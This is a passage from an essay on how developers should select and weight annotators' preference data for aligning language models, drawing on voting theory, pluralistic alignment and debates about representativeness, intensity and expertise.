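Whether efficiency justifies reducing some people's share of the data depends on who gains. If a filter improves everyone's answers, the people whose share fell lose only influence. When people want opposite answers to a question, a filter that improves the answer for one group makes it worse for another, while the developer keeps the money saved on labelling. A developer can sometimes avoid this conflict by selecting unusual examples and then weighting them back to their original share, though the weights may not work fully in a large network.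 The complaint is strongest against a filter that shifts weight between people who disagree without this correction.

### Evidence or votes

The main objection to the complaint that discarding redundant comparisons takes influence from annotators is that training data is evidence, not a set of votes. On this view, an annotator loses no influence when a developer discards a redundant comparison, just as a patient loses none when a laboratory discards a duplicate blood sample.

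Coyne distinguishes three roles for an annotator's judgement. It can extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning it to their own preferences. A judgement can also be evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or it can carry authority, as a vote does, which gives the designers a reason to act on it even if they think it mistaken.

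Coyne thinks annotators can have authority only as a group that is random or representative, and probably only if the designers have agreed to be bound by the group. Few preference datasets meet either condition, so the objection is right about most of the data developers now hold. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Data used as evidence of what a community believes should reflect how common each view is. If 10% of people find swear words in quoted song lyrics offensive, a dataset in which a third of annotators do is wrong about the community. Someone can also accept that the public hasn't yet been given a vote and still argue that it should have one.

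The objection is strongest for something like a programming question. If a user asks why a loop runs one time too many, the developer can run both suggested fixes. If one fails, it doesn't matter that 60% of annotators prefer it. Annotators' preferences should count only on matters of taste, such as which working fix is easier to read.

Medical facts are similar, except that answers are harder to test, so developers have to rely on people. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of picking the right dose of a drug, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites as a reason to want more annotators. But one pharmacist who is right 95% of the time does better than the 11. And if a common misconception lowers each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority of 11 is right only 25% of the time,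 and adding people lowers that further. Answers here should therefore be weighted by knowledge rather than counted equally. Novelty is still useful for selecting questions, because one about the dose for someone with one kidney is worth keeping even if hardly anyone asks it.

Of two people who have just lost a parent, one may want a prayer and the other a list of people to telephone. Annotators' choices are evidence about what comforts different people, but the majority's choice is weak evidence about what will comfort a particular user. If the model can ask or pick up cues, it needs enough examples of each kind of reply, and including extra examples of a rare kind does little harm. If it can't, the mix of replies in the training data determines which mourners get the wrong kind.

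The complaint is strongest for contested moral questions, such as whether a country should allow assisted dying. Coyne argues that where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, annotators' judgements are not evidence of the answer. The designers must either decide themselves or let a representative group decide. The group's decision is close to a vote, so a selector that triples one side's share of the group changes the result.

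Coyne would also have representative groups decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question may have a factual answer, and bases the argument on the legitimacy of the refusal. But a panel could vote for refusal because many of its members believe something false, and users who wanted the true answer would not get it.

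### Who sorts the prompts

Many prompts belong to more than one kind. A parent who asks whether a baby should sleep in the parents' bed raises a question about medical risk and one about family customs, which vary widely. If the developer treats the whole prompt as medical, annotators from places where sharing a bed is normal look like a source of error. Treating it only as a matter of custom could let a popular but dangerous answer win.

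Coyne proposes splitting the judgement into parts and collecting each part differently. Nurses could check what an answer says about the risk, and parents from varied backgrounds could judge whether it is respectful. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each part counts. Coyne says the same three-way choice applies to that decision.

Disagreement among annotators can't automatically separate questions with right answers from questions of custom. People disagree about doses, which have right answers, and a whole panel can agree on a custom that another country rejects. Typical instructions don't help either. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but as Coyne points out, an annotator could read this as asking for company policy, personal judgement or community standards. If different annotators applied different ones, the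 dataset mixes evidence with something like votes, and no later weighting can separate them.

In practice the developer does the sorting, which gives it a good deal of power. Coyne warns of developers who advertise that the public or independent experts decided, while keeping most of the control themselves, which makes others appear responsible for any harm. A developer could reduce that risk by publishing the sorting rule and letting a representative group check a sample of the results.

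### Ten places to fill

When a prompt calls for something like a vote or an estimate of opinion, the developer needs a standard for how much weight to give each view. Suppose that in a population of 100, 60 people hold one view, 30 hold a second and 10 hold a third. The developer has 10 places to fill, such as seats on a panel or examples in a small training set.

Economists and computer scientists study such choices as multi-winner voting. *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?* (Elkind, Skowron and colleagues, 2019) describes three uses with different aims. A parliament should reflect its voters in proportion. The films on a long flight should be diverse, so that every passenger finds something to watch. A shortlist for a prize should contain the strongest candidates. If two candidates are very similar, the shortlist should include both or neither, whereas a filter for near-duplicates keeps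 exactly one.

Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, give a single formula that covers all three aims. Each person approves some of the candidates, and $x_i$ is the number of winners that person $i$ approves. The rule picks the set of winners with the highest total

$$\sum_i w(x_i),$$

and everything depends on the function $w$. If $w(x)=x$, every extra winner counts in full and the 60 take all ten places.

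If $w(x)=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1x$, a person's second winner adds half as much as the first, and the third adds a third as much as the first. The sixth place for the 60 ($60/6$), the third for the 30 ($30/3$) and the first for the ten ($10/1$) each add 10. A seventh place for the 60 would add only 8.6, so the groups get 6, 3 and 1 places.

If $w$ is 1 for anyone with at least one approved winner and 0 for everyone else, the score depends only on how many people have an approved winner. Each of the three views gets one place, and the other seven places can go to any of them without changing the score, so a split of 8, 1 and 1 scores the same as 1, 1 and 8. This is the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which Elkind and colleagues recommend for choices like the films.

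The Chamberlin–Courant rule aims for coverage, and one winner can represent any number of people. Monroe's rule makes representation proportional by also requiring every winner to represent about the same number, here ten. The 60 then need six representatives, the 30 need three and the ten need one. The distinction between coverage and proportionality is less clear in practice. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) reports that researchers have described the Chamberlin–Courant rule as both diverse and proportional.

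The table compares the standards. Its last column shows the weight of a person in the smallest group divided by the weight of a person in the largest.

| Standard | The 60 | The 30 | The ten | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most total support | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportion to people | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportion to square roots | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Equal voice for each view | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6 |
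| Priority to the worst served (one case) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Coverage | at least 1 | at least 1 | at least 1 | 0.75 to 48 |

The square-root row is a compromise. Lackner and Skowron trace the rule to Lionel Penrose and note that others have proposed it for voting weights in the Council of the European Union. The worst-served row depends on an assumption about need. Suppose a model's error for each group is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's places, and is twice as high for the smallest group as for the others with the same number of places. Giving the smallest group 6 places and the other two groups 2 each then makes the highest error as low as possible. If the groups had equal needs, giving priority to the worst served would produce the same result as equal voice.

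Two of the selectors described earlier correspond to these standards. Facility location is the Chamberlin–Courant rule with similarity in place of approval, while farthest-first is based on the worst case instead of total similarity. *Multiwinner Elections under Minimax Chamberlin-Courant Rule in Euclidean Space* (2022) calls the total a utilitarian objective and the worst case an egalitarian one. But the most distant example in an embedding may be a garbled recipe request, so distance is a poor measure of how badly a model serves anyone.

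Proportion and coverage conflict less as the number of places grows. Under proportion, a view held by 1% of people gets none of ten places but 100 of 10,000, which may be enough to learn from. In large datasets, the two standards differ mainly on very rare views. They differ much more for annotator panels, which are small. Equal voice conflicts with proportion however many places there are.

### Proportion and equal voice

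Proportional representation gives every person equal weight, and nobody has to list the views first. A random draw of people achieves it on average, even for views that no researcher has thought of. Voting theory also defines a precise minimum. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) notes that researchers usually define proportionality by conditions instead of by a score. A prominent condition is extended justified representation. With ten places, it requires that if at least $\ell$ tenths of the people all approve the same $\ell$ candidates, at least one of those people must approve $\ell$ of the winners. In the example, this guarantees the groups 6, 3 and 1 places, but a group of nine people would have no guaranteed place.

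However, proportional data doesn't lead to proportional treatment. With the 60 to 40 split in the earlier example, the 40 people would see their answer less than 2% of the time. People whose religion puts them in the minority on most questions that matter to them would find little comfort in a common defence of majority rule, which Coyne mentions, that those who lose on one question may win on others.

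In *Discursive Representation*, the political scientists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) make the best-known case for equal voice. They want to represent discourses, such as environmental justice and market liberalism. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, with its own assumptions about who can act and why. Dryzek and Niemeyer propose a Chamber of Discourses in which every relevant discourse has a voice, however many people subscribe to it.

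They argue mainly that policies improve when people criticise them from every angle, and that an angle is useful even if few people take it. The Catholic Church once appointed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints, even though perhaps nobody held that position. Representing views in proportion to how many people hold them can also harm a discussion, because a group that starts with a strong majority tends to move towards a more extreme version of its original view.

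They also make a moral argument. One person can hold several discourses at once, and representing each of them represents more of the person. For example, a government employee might prefer one party on moral grounds but vote for another to protect their job. Counting only the vote leaves out the moral view.

These are good arguments about discussion, but training on comparisons involves no discussion in which people could hear a criticism and change their minds. The loss function adds up choices, so giving the ten people a third of the places gives them a third of the votes. Dryzek and Niemeyer themselves separate discussion from decision-making. They leave open how their chamber should reach decisions, allow that it might only advise, and see no justification for giving a discourse a veto.

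Equal voice also depends on how the views are counted. If the ten people turn out to hold two distinct views, with five people each, there are four views instead of three, and their combined share rises from a third to a half even though nobody has changed their mind. Clones of an answer cause a similar problem for average win rates.

Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that researchers can measure discourses. In one method, several hundred people each sort 35 to 60 statements from most agree to most disagree, and a statistical analysis finds the main patterns. The person whose sorting best fits a pattern can then represent it. A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three patterns. The people who fit them best scored 70, 60 and 59, where 100 is a perfect match, so even they held the discourse only in part. Dryzek and Niemeyer also admit that different methods can yield different lists of discourses,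 and that choosing whoever fits one discourse best looks "a bit like selecting for extremism". The same worry applies to a selector that picks the annotator least like the others.

### The worst served and the uncovered

Rawls's standard, which gives priority to the worst served, is appealing because it gives a small group that a model serves badly a stronger claim to the next hundred examples than a large group the model already serves well. Xu and colleagues describe minority regret, which measures how much worse a model serves a minority than a model built for that minority would. They cite MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that trains for the worst-served group instead of the average.

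A rule that always helps the worst-predicted annotator would keep giving weight to people who click at random. A group with demands that are very hard to meet could take up most of the data, as the ten people did when they took six of the ten places. The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups, because a subgroup that nobody has defined can't be counted as the worst served. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society and people's shares of things like income and opportunity. Being outvoted about the length of an answer is not a comparable disadvantage, though being unable to use a public service in one's own dialect might be.

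The argument for coverage is that the first example of a view matters far more than the second, because a developer with no examples of a view can't know what its holders want. *Utilitarian Welfare and Representation Guarantees of Approval-Based Multiwinner Rules* (2018) illustrates coverage with hospitals, which a planner would place so that they reach as many citizens as possible.

But coverage can give a very small group too much weight. In one of Lackner and Skowron's examples, 66 people approve three candidates, 33 approve a fourth and one person approves a fifth, and there are three places. Full coverage gives that one person a third of the committee. Coverage also requires only one place per group, so it would allow a panel on which the 30 have as few seats as the ten. And a single representative may be careless or odd. Most importantly, people in an election choose who represents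 them, whereas a selector assumes that a prompt represents its neighbours because their embeddings are close, without any input from the people who wrote them.

A developer can use one standard to choose whom to listen to and another to count what they said. With ten annotators, the developer could hire four from the 60, three from the 30 and three from the ten, and then weight each person's judgements by 15, 10 and 3.3 respectively. The ten people would have three annotators instead of one to explain what they want, but still only 10% of the total weight. By Kish's formula, the panel would be about as precise as eight people drawn at random, which is a small loss. The developer would have to know who holds which view before hiring anyone, which may take a survey.

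### Three kinds of pluralism

The right weights also depend on what the model will do with a range of views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, usually within one response. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.) A steerable model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks it to. A distributional model gives each answer as often as some population would.

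If people split 60%, 30% and 10% among three views on a moral question, an Overton model would describe all three views. A distributional model would give the first view to 60% of the people who asked, the second to 30% and the third to 10%. A steerable model would give each user the view they specified.

Distributional pluralism sounds the most democratic, but it suits advice badly. If the 100 people each ask the question once, the chance that a person gets their own view is

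$$0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.46.$$

A model that always gave the majority's view would match 60% of people, while a perfectly steerable one would match everyone. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, for example to try out a survey before paying for it. For that purpose, the training data should represent views in proportion to how many people hold them, and an uncorrected novelty filter would skew the result.

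An Overton model needs enough data about each view to describe it well, which is closer to coverage or equal voice. The hard question is which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 5%, the ten people's view would appear in every response. With a minimum of 15%, it would appear in none unless evidence supported it. Giving every included view the same space can create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that 2024 models struggled to do this.

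Steerable pluralism comes closest to serving the people whom models serve worst, because the model is judged on whether it can follow each perspective faithfully. But somebody must decide which perspectives are acceptable, and a model that takes on the perspective of a whole culture or religion can reduce it to a stereotype. Users also have to say what they want, which a grieving person may not be able to do.

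Researchers have pursued all three since 2024. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models fitted to individual users as one method for steering, and surveys of public opinion as the usual test of distributional pluralism. Early attempts at Overton pluralism combined a main model with several others trained on particular communities, and needed another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives directly. The choice of training data then matters more, because there is no separate community model to supply a view missing from the data.

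### Representative of whom

Developers could agree that a view's weight should be proportional and still disagree about what it should be proportional to. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) shows that people use "representative" to mean at least three things: typical of a group, in the same proportions as a population, or inclusive of its variety. In the example, a developer could honestly call any of three panels of ten people representative: one drawn entirely from the 60 (typical), one split 6, 3 and 1 (proportionate), or one split 4, 3 and 3 (inclusive).

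Chasalow and Levy also point out that researchers often say a summarising algorithm picks a "representative set" from a dataset. That set may represent the dataset perfectly but not the public, because the dataset itself didn't represent the public. Suppose 10% of adults hold a view but only 2% of a chatbot's users do, because the others stopped using it after bad answers. A selector that preserves the pool's proportions keeps the view at 2%. A novelty filter with a selection ratio of 5 would bring it back to 10%, but only by coincidence.

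Past data can mislead even if it is accurate. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black and white customers the same premiums but offered Black customers only two thirds of the benefit, citing mortality figures from the 1870 census. Activists replied that death rates could change now that slavery had ended, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the rates were. Several northern states passed laws against the practice. Similarly, a group's share of last year's users is a poor guide to what a system owes that group if it has served them badly so far.

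The people who use a system may not be the people it affects most. If a letting agency uses a model to sort messages from tenants, the agency's staff write the instructions and rate the results, while the tenants wait for repairs. Chasalow and Levy note that calls for public participation in machine learning usually refer to the affected population, not a whole nation. Sana and colleagues chose American adults as their target population, which makes sense for a test against principles written by Americans but would be hard to defend for a chatbot used around the world. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest representing discourses rather than people, since nobody needs a list of voters to see that an argument is missing. That helps to decide what a discussion should include, but not what share of a vote 10% of an undefined population should have.

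Representing people's views in the right proportions doesn't give them control over how their information is used. When the US government replaced volunteer crop reporters with random samples of farmers, its figures became more representative, but farmers had less involvement in how officials collected and used the data. Similarly, a person whose conversation ends up in a training set usually has no say in what the developer does with it.

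### Intensity and expertise

Counting each person's preference equally ignores how much people care. Suppose 90 people slightly enjoy a joke in a reply, each gaining 1, while it deeply hurts ten others, each losing 20. The reply with the joke wins 90% of the comparisons, even though it leaves people worse off by 110 in total. This is a strong reason to count intensity, which can justify giving a rare view more weight than the share of people who hold it.

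The objection is that nobody can easily check the 20. People who expect strong feelings to count have a reason to exaggerate them, and one person's 20 may be another's 5. Asking what people find acceptable helps a little, but Lackner and Skowron note that a plain approval ballot doesn't distinguish a candidate someone opposes from one they merely don't mind. One compromise is to give everyone the same number of points to spread over many questions. People can then have more say on the questions that matter most to them and less on the others, while everyone's total say stays equal. This would require the same people to judge many of the same questions, and few preference datasets are collected that way.

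Whether expertise should count depends on what the developer is asking, as American crop reports illustrate. In 1862 a farming magazine asked its readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local harvest, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were valuable because they were unlike their neighbours and could judge other people's fields. By the 1920s the figures had become unreliable, partly because neighbours misled the reporters, and the department asked farmers to report only on their own farms. It then mattered whether the reporters were like other farmers.

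Coyne draws on the idea that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, and concludes that a search for harms needs a wide range of annotators more than it needs a group that matches the population. This gives a reason besides efficiency to use novelty-seeking selection, but only when the task is to find harms. For example, a panel looking for ways a chatbot could fail deaf users should include several deaf people, even though they are a small part of the population. But in a vote on how the same chatbot should discuss abortion, being deaf is no reason for someone to be counted more than once.
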